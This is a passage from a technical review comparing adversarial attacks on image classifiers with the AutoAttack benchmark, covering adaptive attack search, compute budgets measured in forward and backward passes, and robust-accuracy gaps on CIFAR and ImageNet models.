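| CIFAR-100 | Standard (PGD) | 25.20 | 16.56 | 10.55 | +14.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | Consistency | 25.66 | 19.16 | 14.21 | +11.45 |
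| CIFAR-100 | MART | 27.44 | 20.92 | 17.33 | +10.11 |

The 100-step version beat AutoAttack on all six models. On the first, it passed AutoAttack's result after three steps.

These gaps show that AutoAttack's figures for DUCAT were far too high, but not that its search methods are weak. According to Yu and colleagues, its attacks optimized the wrong objective. An evaluator could correct this by merging each class with its dummy and giving AutoAttack the higher of the two logits, so that the ordinary margin loss matches the model's real decision rule.

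The comparison does not include such a version. It might still be weaker than DAWA, because its gradient would lower only the higher of the two logits at each step. When Yu and colleagues gave DAWA a similar hard switch by making c very large, it broke fewer images than with gradual weighting.

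## Attacks searched for each defence, where the gaps are large

AutoAttack greatly overestimates the robustness of several defences, including DUCAT. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that assembles a separate attack for each defence from a library of known parts. The paper compares the tool with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 models. On ten models, the searched attacks succeeded on 3 to 51 percentage points more images. All ten use a detector, random changes to the input or a component that disrupts gradients. On the seven models that rely on adversarial training alone, the gap was at most 0.09 points.

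The tool, called Adaptive AutoAttack, tailors its output to one model and usually produces three attacks that run in sequence. Most of its results are therefore for small ensembles, not single attacks.

### The library of parts

Yao and colleagues took apart earlier attacks on individual defences and sorted the parts into three groups:

- Attack algorithms: The library has eight, including PGD, APGD, FAB, Square Attack and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The search also sets their parameters, such as 20 to 500 steps for APGD. If a model behaves randomly, the attack can average its gradient over several random draws.
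- Losses: The five options are cross-entropy, the margin loss, the DLR loss, the true class's score alone, and a loss that pulls the image's logits towards those of a natural image from another class. Most can use either logits or probabilities, so the library already contained the probability margin that PMA later adopted.
- Changes to the network: The tool can remove a layer if its input and output have the same dimensions. It can also keep the layer but replace its gradient with that of a smooth approximation.

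The last option helps against layers such as JPEG compression, whose rounding leaves no useful gradient. The attack runs the real compression on the image, but computes the gradient as if the layer had returned the image unchanged. This works because a compressed image is close to the original. For other layers, the tool can train a small network to imitate the layer. Thermometer encoding, for example, converts each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. On a model that uses it, APGD-CE left 18.5% of images correctly classified when it computed the gradient as if the layer did nothing, and 3.7% when it used a two-layer network to imitate the layer.

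The tool uses the altered network only to produce candidate images, which it then tests on the original model. A poor approximation can therefore make an attack fail, but it cannot create a false success.

### The search

The search has four steps:

1. The tool runs APGD-CE with each possible change to the network and keeps the changes that help the attack most.
2. It draws 100 images at random and tries 64 configurations on them, where a configuration is an algorithm with its parameters and loss. A statistical model uses the scores so far to propose each new configuration.
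3. It tests the best 16 configurations on 200 images and the best 4 of those on 400, then selects the winner.
4. It sets aside every image that the winner breaks, and repeats steps 2 and 3 on the rest to find a second attack and then a third.

Steps 2 and 3 require 11,200 attacks on single images, slightly more than one attack on the full test set. The tool rejects any configuration that exceeds a time limit, which Yao and colleagues set at 0.5 to 3 seconds per image depending on the model.

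The library seems to matter more than how the tool searches it. On nine models, choosing configurations with the statistical model improved the score by an average of only 1.3 points over choosing them at random, though the gain reached 8 points on one model. Removing the choice of loss lowered the score by an average of 3 points.

### Results on 24 defences

The table lists the ten models with large gaps. Robust accuracies are in percent, and times are in minutes on one graphics processor. The times in the last column include the search.

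| Defence | AutoAttack | Searched attack | Gap | AutoAttack's time | Search and attack time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based detector (Stutz) | 77.64 | 26.87 | +50.77 | 101 | 864 |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained, limit 4/255 | 64.91 | 17.70 | +47.21 | 157 | 3,828 |
| Random input transformations (Guo) | 22.30 | 12.14 | +10.16 | 19 | 116 |
| Energy-based classifier with JPEG compression and reverse sigmoid | 15.27 | 5.24 | +10.03 | 261 | 825 |
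| Energy-based classifier with random rotation | 22.29 | 13.45 | +8.84 | 114 | 1,397 |
| k-winners-take-all, not adversarially trained | 19.82 | 11.11 | +8.71 | 49 | 211 |
| AWP with random rotation | 49.53 | 41.99 | +7.54 | 255 | 1,362 |
| Noise and distance detector (Hu) | 6.25 | 3.07 | +3.18 | 110 | 558 |
| Detector network (Metzen) | 6.17 | 3.04 | +3.13 | 21 | 93 |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained, limit 8/255 | 5.40 | 2.31 | +3.09 | 95 | 974 |

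The two largest gaps required special settings. For the Stutz model, Yao and colleagues allowed eight attacks instead of three, although three already gave a gap of 38.10 points. For the second model, they raised the time limit to 30 seconds per image. With the standard limit, the gap was only 1.35 points.

On the other 14 models, the searched attacks were stronger than AutoAttack on 11 and weaker on three, and the difference never exceeded 0.68 points. Some of these small advantages could be due to chance. On AWP, for example, three runs of the tool left 60.43%, 60.04% and 60.01% of images correctly classified. The main comparison uses 60.01%, the only one of the three figures below AutoAttack's 60.04%.

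Yao and colleagues describe the attacks found for these 14 models as typically twice as fast as AutoAttack, not counting the time spent searching for them. With the search included, the tool took longer than AutoAttack on all 24 models, ranging from 1.2 times to more than 20 times as long. An evaluator also has to repeat the search for every new defence.

### Where the large gaps occur

Grouping the defences by type shows a clear pattern. A gap counts as large here if it is at least 3 points.

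| Type of defence | Models | Large gaps | Range of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 7 | 0 | −0.37 to +0.09 |
| Other changes to the network or its training | 3 | 0 | −0.01 to +0.14 |
| Layers without a usable gradient | 5 | 1 | +0.20 to +10.03 |
| Random changes to the input | 3 | 3 | +7.54 to +10.16 |
| k-winners-take-all | 3 | 3 | +3.09 to +47.21 |
| Detectors | 3 | 3 | +3.13 to +50.77 |

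Some of the gaps are small because little accuracy was left to remove. AutoAttack had already reduced robust accuracy to about 5% or less on five of the 14 models.

Yao and colleagues made the energy-based classifier appear more robust by adding JPEG compression and a reverse sigmoid, which distorts the output scores to hide the gradient. The share of images it classified correctly under AutoAttack rose from 5.15% to 15.27%. The researchers had given AutoAttack a gradient approximation for the compression, but it could not remove layers. The search tool removed both layers and reduced the share to 5.24%, almost the same as for the original classifier.

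When a defence includes a detector, the attack must fool the classifier without being rejected. None of the attacks in the library accounts for a detector, but the tool scores each configuration on the complete defence, so it favours those that also evade the detector. The Stutz model rejects images that it classifies with low confidence. Against it, the search selected Square Attack and APGD with the probability margin, a loss that rewards confident mistakes. Hu's detector rejects images whose label changes under random noise and images too far from the boundary between classes. Against this detector, a fairly weak version of PGD worked best because it did not make the model overconfident. An attack tuned for one of these detectors would probably do badly on the other.

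None of the ten large-gap models is the kind of defence that RobustBench ranks. Seven break its rules on usable gradients or consistent answers, and the other three can refuse to classify an image. The large gaps are therefore evidence against using AutoAttack as the only test of an unusual defence, but they do not suggest similar errors in the leaderboard's figures for ordinary adversarially trained models.

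### How k-winners-take-all hides its weakness

The 47-point gap comes from a defence by Xiao and colleagues that replaces a network's usual activation function with k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. FAB-T also failed against their model in Croce and Hein's tests.

Suppose a layer has outputs of 5, 3, 2.9 and 1, and k is 2. The function passes on 5, 3, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 3.1, the function passes on 5, 0, 3.1 and 0, so the next layer receives a very different input. Such jumps occur throughout the network.

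Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, plotted the true class's lead as an image moved in a random direction. Over a change of only 0.1% to the input, the lead stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed constant again. The gradient reflects only the flat stretch around the current image, not the next jump. PGD's steps are much longer than that stretch, so the gradient gives them almost no guidance. In a 400-step run, the loss fluctuated widely and PGD seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

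Comparing more distant points reveals the overall slope. For example, let the loss be x rounded down to a whole number. At x = 3.4 its derivative is zero, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But the loss is 1 at x = 1.4 and 5 at x = 5.4, so it rises by an average of 1 per unit. Tramèr and colleagues did something similar with 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. This reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all model to 0.16%, whereas its developers had reported 50.0%.

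Yao and colleagues' library includes natural evolution strategies (NES), an algorithm that estimates the slope from the model's scores at up to 4,000 random nearby points per step. With a time limit of one second per image, the search selected three versions of APGD, presumably because NES was too slow, and robust accuracy only fell to 63.56%. With 30 seconds, it selected a single attack, NES with the probability margin, which reduced robust accuracy to 17.70%. That attack ran for 38 hours after a 26-hour search, while AutoAttack took less than three hours.

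The choice of algorithm therefore exposed the weakness, but only after Yao and colleagues allowed more time. AutoAttack's Square Attack accepts only immediate improvements, so the jumps may have misled it too. However, 30 restarts helped on Xiao's model. For the k-winners-take-all model with a limit of 8/255, the search likewise chose three versions of Square Attack.

### Whether a tool can replace an expert

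Tramèr and colleagues had argued a year earlier that no one can automate adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. They broke 13 defences from leading conferences, although nearly all the developers had tested their own defences with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all 13. AutoAttack's developers had tested four of the same defences, and the ensemble only partially broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

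They also state an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They therefore regard tests with existing attacks as useful sanity checks, and advise against using their own attacks as templates.

However, Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, and they blame the failed evaluations on poor method rather than a lack of tools. If known techniques are enough, a program that tries many combinations might find the right one. Yao and colleagues tested this on three defences for which experts had designed attacks that the library did not contain. (For k-winners-take-all, they removed NES from the library.)

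| Defence | AutoAttack | Searched attacks | Attack designed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based detector (Stutz) | 77.64 | 39.54 with three, 26.87 with eight | 31.6 |
| k-winners-take-all, limit 8/255 | 5.40 | 2.31 | 0.16 |
| Noise and distance detector (Hu) | 6.25 | 3.07 | 0 |

The Stutz model is the best evidence for automation. The tool assembled attacks similar to the expert's and outperformed them when allowed eight attacks. The other two cases are less informative because AutoAttack had already broken most of the images, and the expert attacks were still stronger. Those expert results come from Tramèr and colleagues, who may also have attacked different copies of the models.

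The no-free-lunch argument still applies to the tool. A fixed library with a search procedure is itself an attack, so someone could design a defence that none of its combinations breaks. Yao and colleagues accept that the library is incomplete and that experts will have to invent new kinds of attack. The library was also built with hindsight, from parts of attacks that had already broken similar defences, so defences invented after it would be a harder test.

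A broad search can also miss improvements that a well-designed single attack finds. On FeaScatter, the search tool left 37.11% of images correctly classified, while AutoAttack left 36.74% in the same test. LAFEAT and A3 had reduced that share to about 36%.

Language models could automate more of the expert's work, because they can read a defence's code and write a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a course. An agent succeeded if it cut the defended model's accuracy by more than half. The best single agent on the research code converted 31 of the 51 defences into a usable form, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. It never found a remedy when gradients existed but pointed in useless directions, as they do with k-winners-take-all.

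The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, which tested newer models, reports that several agents together broke 37% of the research implementations and 87% of the simplified ones. Both versions of the paper date from 2025, so they are weak evidence about what current agents can do.

Fixed tests remain common even for unusual defences. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which proposes a new kind of defence, still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. *Claudini* (2026), a paper on attacks against language models, argues that every defence should at least be tested against automated attacks tailored to it. Tramèr and colleagues' theorem is compatible with this requirement, but it implies that a defence could pass such tests and still not be robust.

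## Whether the comparisons used equal compute

Most of the single attacks that beat AutoAttack used less computation than the ensemble, so extra computation does not explain their results. LAFEAT is the main exception. However, it is easy to use less computation than AutoAttack, because about four fifths of its maximum compute goes to FAB-T and Square Attack, which break very few additional images on ordinary adversarially trained models. A stricter test would give APGD-T, AutoAttack's strongest component, the same number of passes through the network as the attack it is compared with.

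### AutoAttack's cost in passes

Papers often match attacks by number of steps, but Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that this is not enough for a fair comparison. Many attacks need one forward and one backward pass per step, while others add restarts or tune their own settings as they run. Counting every pass avoids this problem.

Melamed and colleagues made such a count for AutoAttack. It applies to an image that withstands all four components, the case that takes the most compute.

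| Component | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| APGD-T | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| FAB-T | 1,827 | 900 | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| AutoAttack | 7,827 | 1,900 | 9,727 |

FAB-T takes 100 steps against each of nine targets. Each step needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and each target needs three more forward passes.

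MALT needs at most 1,900 passes, about a fifth of AutoAttack's total but almost as many as the 2,000 of APGD-CE and APGD-T together. The saving therefore comes from leaving out FAB-T and Square Attack, and running only the two APGD components would save nearly as many passes.

The measured savings are close to this estimate. Melamed and colleagues timed both attacks on the same GPU and the same random batches of images. MALT was 4.9 to 5.2 times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet, but only 3.4 to 3.9 times as fast on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack's early components succeed on more of the CIFAR-100 images, so fewer images reach its time-consuming later components.

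The count treats a forward and a backward pass as using equal compute, which is roughly right. *Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) gives timings that can be used to check this, because APGD-T uses equal numbers of both passes and Square Attack uses only forward passes. An average APGD-T pass took about 10% longer than a Square Attack pass on two large CIFAR-10 models, and 38% longer on a smaller network. The total number of passes therefore slightly understates the compute used by gradient attacks such as MALT.

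### The challengers on the same scale

The next table gives each challenger's maximum on this scale for one CIFAR image (ImageNet for MALT). It assumes one forward and one backward pass per step.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total | Not included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMA | 100 | 100 | 200 | |
| MD-MT | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | |
| MALT | 900 | 1,000 | 1,900 | |
| DAWA, longer version | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | |
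| MAMA | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | Training the optimizer |
| A3 | about 2,300 | about 2,300 | about 4,600 | |
| AutoAttack | 7,827 | 1,900 | 9,727 | |
| LAFEAT, standard | 6,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | Training the heads |
| LAFEAT, larger version | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | Training the heads |

The A3 figure is an estimate for an image that stays near the top of its ranking on a model like TRADES. CR is missing because its maximum depends on how many restarts an image gets.

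LAFEAT uses fewer forward passes than AutoAttack, which is the measure its developers used to compare the two, but more compute in total. MAMA's developers reported about 7,400 forward passes for AutoAttack, LAFEAT's developers reported 8,300, and Melamed and colleagues reported 7,827. These figures probably differ because of FAB-T, since AutoAttack's other three components take a fixed 6,000 forward passes.

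Counted in backward passes alone, MAMA costs slightly more than AutoAttack and standard LAFEAT more than three times as much.

Both attacks need additional compute for training. Training LAFEAT's heads takes as much compute as 500 forward passes for each of the 10,000 test images, and it must be repeated for every new model. The compute used to train MAMA's optimizer is spread over all the evaluations that use it.

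Two early results against AutoAttack used far more compute than any standard competing attack. On the model by Qin and colleagues, a PGD attack beat AutoAttack by three images, but it took 36,000 steps, or about 72,000 passes per image. On the model by Xiao and colleagues, Square Attack was run with 30 restarts, which could take 150,000 forward passes.

### Maximum and average cost

Some papers report the average number of passes an attack uses per image over the whole test set, which is much lower than its maximum. AutoAttack runs its full 9,727 passes only on images that survive. When Scionis and colleagues tested it on 1,000 images with a CIFAR-10 model by Cui and colleagues, 67.8% of the images survived. Those images alone account for about 6,600 of the measured average of 6,687 passes per test image, so the images that broke added little.

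A3 and CR save even more computation on average than the table suggests, because they stop attacking most surviving images early. On the TRADES model, A3 averaged about 178 backward passes per test image, compared with about 1,040 for AutoAttack. CR averaged 62 on the CIFAR-10 model by Cui and colleagues. AutoAttack's two APGD components would need 1,000 backward passes for each of the 6,755 images that survived both attacks, which averages to at least 676 per test image. CR therefore used less than a tenth as many as these two components alone would need.

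However, attacks with the same average can distribute their compute differently across images. One that matched A3's average but treated all images alike would search the promising ones much less thoroughly.

### APGD-T alone against the ensemble

The Margin Decomposition experiments show how much AutoAttack gains from its components other than APGD-T. Ma and colleagues ran APGD-T alone on the same 17 CIFAR-10 models as the full ensemble. They also ran MD-MT with the same number of steps per target. The last two columns show how many percentage points lower robust accuracy was than under APGD-T alone, so a negative value means APGD-T was the stronger attack.

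| Defence | APGD-T alone | Further drop with all of AutoAttack | Further drop with MD-MT instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | 38.55 | 1.94 | 1.52 |
| Sense | 35.94 | 1.75 | 1.07 |
| Adv-Interp | 37.53 | 1.07 | −0.01 |
| FeaScatter | 37.29 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| MMA | 41.72 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| SAT | 44.52 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| UAT | 56.16 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Dynamic | 42.93 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| JARN-AT1 | 16.58 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
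| RST | 59.58 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| AT-HE | 51.10 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| AT-ES | 52.35 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MART | 50.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| R-WRN | 62.55 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| AWP | 60.05 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| TRADES | 52.53 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| AT-PT | 54.88 | −0.03 | 0.01 |

On 12 of the 17 models, the three components other than APGD-T lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.07 points, or seven images. They take up to 7,927 passes on each surviving image, more than four times as many as APGD-T. The two negative values in the AutoAttack column must come from separate runs.

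The other components mattered much more on the remaining five models, all of which Ma and colleagues classify as having imbalanced gradients. On four of these models, the other components lowered robust accuracy by 0.64 to 1.94 points. They can also help somewhat against an ordinary model. In Croce and Hein's original tests on the Madry model, AutoAttack broke 24 more images than APGD-T alone.

*Less Is More?* tests the components more directly by adding them one at a time in AutoAttack's usual order. Melis and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four models. Three are adversarially trained, and the fourth is a sparse ResNet-18 that relies on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, followed by the average number of passes per image, under the L-infinity limit, with AutoAttack's usual random starting points.

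| Components | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | Sparse ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 71.4 (196) | 61.2 (186) | 60.0 (195) | 34.4 (142) |
| + APGD-T | 67.8 (1,440) | 58.6 (1,260) | 58.1 (1,261) | 23.3 (610) |
| + FAB-T | 67.8 (3,290) | 58.6 (2,859) | 58.0 (2,844) | 23.3 (1,210) |
| + Square Attack | 67.8 (6,683) | 58.6 (5,791) | 58.0 (5,746) | 13.7 (1,766) |

On the three adversarially trained models, adding FAB-T and Square Attack broke only one more image and more than quadrupled the compute the evaluation needed, but on the sparse network, Square Attack alone broke 96 more images. Melis and colleagues conclude that the extra components are not worth the added compute on standard robust models.

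With 1,000 images, though, each image counts for 0.1 percentage points. Many challengers beat AutoAttack by about that much on the full test set, so the experiment is too coarse to show whether FAB-T and Square Attack make a difference that small. The evaluator also has to know in advance that a model has usable gradients. AutoAttack runs Square Attack partly to check this.

### BETA and APGD-T with 30 steps

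BETA (Best Targeted Attack) comes close to matching AutoAttack with few passes. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, prove that an attack which finds the largest margin over all wrong classes and permitted changes will always find an adversarial example if one exists. However, no real attack on a deep network is guaranteed to find this maximum.

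BETA searches for an adversarial perturbation by raising the margin of each wrong class separately with the RMSprop optimizer, then keeps the best result. With 30 steps for each of nine classes, it needs about 540 passes per image, one eighteenth of AutoAttack's maximum. On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, robust accuracy under BETA was only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack.

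This result is better evidence for targeted attacks in general than for BETA. Robey and colleagues also ran APGD-T with 30 steps per target. It was stronger than BETA on eight of the nine models and equal on the other, and it came within 0.01 to 0.15 points of AutoAttack. BETA's simple optimizer did well but gave no advantage over APGD-T at equal compute.

The full ensemble used up to 18 times as many passes as 30-step APGD-T to break another 1 to 15 images out of 10,000. Most challengers' gains over AutoAttack are in the same range. An attack can use far less compute than AutoAttack and still find nearly all the same adversarial examples, so a large saving in compute doesn't by itself show that the attack searches better.

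Robey and colleagues call the comparison unfair to BETA because AutoAttack uses five restarts. Melamed and colleagues count only one run per target, which is consistent with the average compute that Scionis and colleagues measured. AutoAttack still used much more compute than BETA, but the gap was smaller than five restarts would imply.

### APGD-T with the challenger's budget

Some of the single attacks can be shown to outperform two of AutoAttack's components at equal compute without a separate experiment. AutoAttack includes APGD-CE and APGD-T, so it breaks every image that either of them breaks in the same run. Together, these two components take at most 2,000 passes. If a single attack uses no more than that and still beats the whole ensemble, then, apart from variation between runs, it also beats the two components combined without using more compute.

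MALT meets this condition with 1,900 passes. The evidence is strongest on ImageNet, where the MALT paper reports its own runs of both attacks. PMA+, the small ensemble of PMA and APGD-T that beat AutoAttack on all 29 models tested, also meets the condition, with at most 2,000 passes. A3 and CR meet it if the evaluator compares average compute, because both use fewer backward passes than AutoAttack's two APGD components.

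MAMA and LAFEAT use more passes than these two components, so some of their advantage could come from longer searching. The comparisons lack a control that gives APGD-T the same number of passes. To match MAMA's 4,000 passes, APGD-T could take about 220 steps per target instead of 100, or run twice from different starting points with slightly fewer passes. For comparison with standard LAFEAT, it could run six times, for a total of 10,800 passes. Ideally, an evaluator would try both longer runs and more restarts, since either could work better for the same number of passes.

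The tests of both attacks partly controlled for compute. In MAMA's tests, an attack with the same 2,000 steps but an ordinary update beat AutoAttack on only two of 12 models, so the number of steps alone is unlikely to explain MAMA's success. LAFEAT's tests removed the trained heads, but this also removed the search over β, which provides extra runs, so the role of compute is less clear for LAFEAT.

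When a new attack was compared with APGD-T using nearly equal compute, the differences were usually small. On Swin-L, MALT broke five more of 5,000 ImageNet images than APGD-T did. MD-MT broke more images than APGD-T on 12 of the 17 models above. Its lead was between 27 and 152 images on four models with imbalanced gradients, and at most six images on the other eight.

Giving AutoAttack more compute would probably not close every gap. Pan and colleagues reran it 100 times, for a total of almost a million passes per image, and ten of the images that CR broke withstood every run, though all ten come from a single model.

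### AttackBench's ranking at 2,000 passes

AttackBench gives every attack the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Once an attack reaches the limit, the software returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so further steps achieve nothing. It also keeps the best adversarial example found at any point in the run, even if the attack returns a worse one.

Cinà and colleagues tested more than 100 implementations of about 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models. They ranked the attacks by how small a change each one needed, rather than by robust accuracy at a single limit. For each model, they plot robust accuracy as the permitted change grows from zero to ε₀, the point where the best attacks together have broken every image. A stronger attack has a smaller area under this curve. Its score is

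(ρ · ε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρ · ε₀ − area for the best attacks combined)

Here ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack. If ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 10, and the two areas are 4.2 and 4.0, the score is 4.8 divided by 5, or 96%. An attack scores 100% only if it always finds a change as small as the smallest one found by any attack.

APGD-T ranked first for L-infinity changes on both datasets. It scored 97.6% on CIFAR-10, just above untargeted APGD with 97.5%, and 99.2% on ImageNet, where the next attack scored 98.2%. The order on CIFAR-10 reversed when Cinà and colleagues attacked one image at a time instead of in batches, with untargeted APGD scoring 98.5% and APGD-T 97.7%.

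This test included none of the attacks reported to outperform AutoAttack in the previous sections, so it does not show how they would rank. APGD-T also ran under unusual conditions. It is designed for one fixed limit, so AttackBench ran it at ten limits and divided the 2,000 passes among them. That left about 200 passes per limit, or only about 11 steps against each of nine targets.

The test also showed that equal budgets do not guarantee a fair comparison. On ImageNet, two implementations of untargeted APGD scored 97.0% and 39.1% with the same number of passes. Cinà and colleagues found that the better one used the DLR loss and the other used cross-entropy. A third implementation, in the library ART, scored 77.5% on CIFAR-10. By default, it used five random starts instead of one, which used up the budget faster. Restarts can weaken an attack under a fixed limit, so a control that gives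 APGD-T more restarts should also give it enough passes to complete them.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses the same framework to judge whether an attack is reliable enough for robustness tests, based on how close the attack comes to the smallest possible change within a fixed number of passes.

### Ensembles with 4,000 to 12,000 passes

In 2026, Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with ensembles built for budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. The ensembles consist of attacks that look for the smallest change that alters the label. AutoAttack has no adjustable budget, so its results are the same in all three comparisons. Scionis and colleagues ran it with its standard settings at ten limits per model, and the figures below are for the usual limit. The test used 30 models and 1,000 images for each.

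Tripling the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 passes changed little under the L-infinity limits. The ensembles' robust accuracy stayed the same on 17 models and fell by 0.1 to 0.6 points on the other 13. The number of models on which the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack rose from 11 to 13.

Even at 12,000 passes, AutoAttack was stronger on the remaining 17 models. Eight of the ensembles' 13 successes were ties, and in three of those ties both methods had broken every image. On the 13 models that Scionis and colleagues had not used to build the ensembles, robust accuracy averaged 0.2 points lower under AutoAttack than under the ensembles.

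Raising the budget lowered the ensembles' figure most on an older ImageNet model by Engstrom and colleagues, from 33.7% to 33.1%. AutoAttack reached 32.2% with an average of only 3,244 passes per image. AutoAttack has two advantages in this comparison. It can stop as soon as it breaks an image at the chosen limit, while the ensembles keep looking for smaller changes. Scionis and colleagues also chose the ensembles' attacks based on how they performed across a range of limits, not just the one at which AutoAttack is tested.

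AutoAttack's efficient use of passes under the L-infinity limit did not carry over to attacks limited by Euclidean length. There, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack with only 4,000 passes on all 13 models not used to build them. At 12,000 passes, the models' robust accuracy was an average of 1.5 points lower under the ensembles than under AutoAttack.

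## How large the gaps are and how tight they show the ensemble to be

On ordinary adversarially trained models, the strongest single attacks break roughly 7 to 19 more images out of 10,000 than AutoAttack does. Repeated runs of one attack usually differ by less than that, so most of these gaps are probably real. They have rarely changed how defences rank. Each gap is only the minimum by which AutoAttack overestimates the true robust accuracy, so the actual error could be larger.

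### The same networks under several attacks

The table lists 13 conventional networks that at least two of the challengers attacked. All figures are percentages. The AutoAttack column gives a range where papers disagree, and the last column is the lowest AutoAttack figure minus the lowest figure from any challenger. The LAFEAT figures are for its larger version, which uses up to 100,000 steps per image. The permitted change is 8/255 except for the two models marked 0.031.

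| Model | No attack | AutoAttack | MAMA | A3 | LAFEAT | Other | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 88.25 | 60.04–60.05 | 59.98 | 59.98 | 59.94 | MD-MT 60.07 | +0.10 |
| RST | 89.69 | 59.53–59.56 | 59.50 | 59.42 | 59.37 | MD-MT 59.55 | +0.16 |
| HYDRA | 88.98 | 57.14–57.20 | 57.12 | 57.06 | 56.98 | | +0.16 |
| Pre-training | 87.11 | 54.91–54.94 | 54.81 | 54.76 | 54.74 | MD-MT 54.87 | +0.17 |
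| AT-HE | 85.14 | 53.74 | 53.70 | 53.67 | 53.64 | | +0.10 |
| Early stopping | 85.34 | 53.42 | 53.37 | 53.33 | 53.32 | | +0.10 |
| Self-adaptive training (0.031) | 83.48 | 53.33–53.34 | 53.27 | 53.20 | 53.19 | | +0.14 |
| TRADES (0.031) | 84.92 | 53.08–53.09 | 53.02 | 53.01 | 52.94 | | +0.14 |
| YOPO | 87.20 | 44.83–44.87 | 44.82 | 44.77 | 44.71 | | +0.12 |
| CIFAR-100, Gowal WideResNet-70-16 | 69.15 | 36.88 | | 36.86 | | MALT 36.81 | +0.07 |
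| CIFAR-100, AWP | 60.38 | 28.86 | 28.85 | 28.78 | 28.77 | | +0.09 |
| CIFAR-100, pre-training | 59.23 | 28.42 | 28.38 | 28.31 | 28.23 | | +0.19 |
| CIFAR-100, early stopping | 53.83 | 18.95–18.96 | 18.92 | 18.90 | 18.86 | | +0.09 |

The median of the last column is 0.12 points, or 12 images. MAMA, A3 and LAFEAT improve on PGD in quite different ways, yet their results differ by at most 15 images on each of the 12 models that all three attacked. LAFEAT is the strongest on all 12 but takes by far the most steps.

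The papers' results are comparable only if they attacked the same trained network, or checkpoint. Accuracy on unaltered images helps check this, because two separately trained networks rarely classify exactly the same number of images correctly. Three of the papers report 87.11% accuracy for the CIFAR-10 pre-training model, although Liu and colleagues list it as a WideResNet-34-10 and *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* lists it as a WideResNet-28-10. The AutoAttack figures also agree to within three images, so one of the labels is probably wrong. LAFEAT's rows can be matched by their AutoAttack figures, which are identical to those of Liu and colleagues on all 12 models. Separate runs would be unlikely to agree so exactly, so Liu and colleagues probably used the same public results page as LAFEAT's developers.

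Some models with the same name are different checkpoints. The MART network that Ma and colleagues attacked classifies 83.62% of unaltered images correctly, while the one in the A3 comparison classifies 87.50% correctly. AutoAttack reduces accuracy to 50.94% on the first and 56.29% on the second. Comparing MD-MT's result on one with AutoAttack's result on the other would therefore show a gap of more than five points that has nothing to do with the attacks. The AT-HE and early stopping models also differ between the two sources, so the table gives no MD-MT figures for them.

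The limit on how much an attack may change each image matters just as much. All the papers seem to have used the same TRADES network, with 84.92% accuracy on unaltered images, but Ma and colleagues attacked it at 8/255 and the others at 0.031, which equals 7.905/255. Raising the limit by this difference of about 1% lowers the network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.08% to 52.54%, or by 54 images. If accuracy falls at a steady rate over this small range, raising the limit from 8/255 to 8.02/255 would lower the TRADES model's accuracy by about 0.1 points.

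### Variation between runs and between papers

Different groups sometimes get different AutoAttack figures for the same network. The largest difference in the table is six images, on HYDRA. The difference is four images on YOPO and zero on several models. Random starting points explain part of this variation, and the changes between library versions that Melamed and colleagues noticed may also explain some.

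These differences matter for the smaller wins. MAMA's paper reports 57.20% for AutoAttack and 57.12% for MAMA on HYDRA, a gap of eight images. With the 57.14% that the other papers report for AutoAttack, the gap shrinks to two images. On YOPO, the gap shrinks from five images to one.

Comparing AutoAttack with one of its components gives a minimum for this variation. On the pre-training model, Ma and colleagues measured 54.88% for APGD-T alone and 54.91% for the ensemble that contains it, so two separate runs must have differed by at least three images.

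Results seem to vary less between repeated runs in one laboratory than between laboratories. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* repeats a short attack with a learned optimizer four times on each of four CIFAR-10 models, and the results for each model differ by at most two images. For ODI with ten restarts, it reports a standard deviation of one or two images.

A gap of six images or fewer between figures from different papers could thus be chance. Every entry in the last column of the table is larger than that. Choosing the lowest of several challengers' figures favours whichever attack was luckiest, so the column slightly overstates how much better any one challenger is. This does not make the column less useful as a correction to AutoAttack, because a successful attack counts even if it was lucky.

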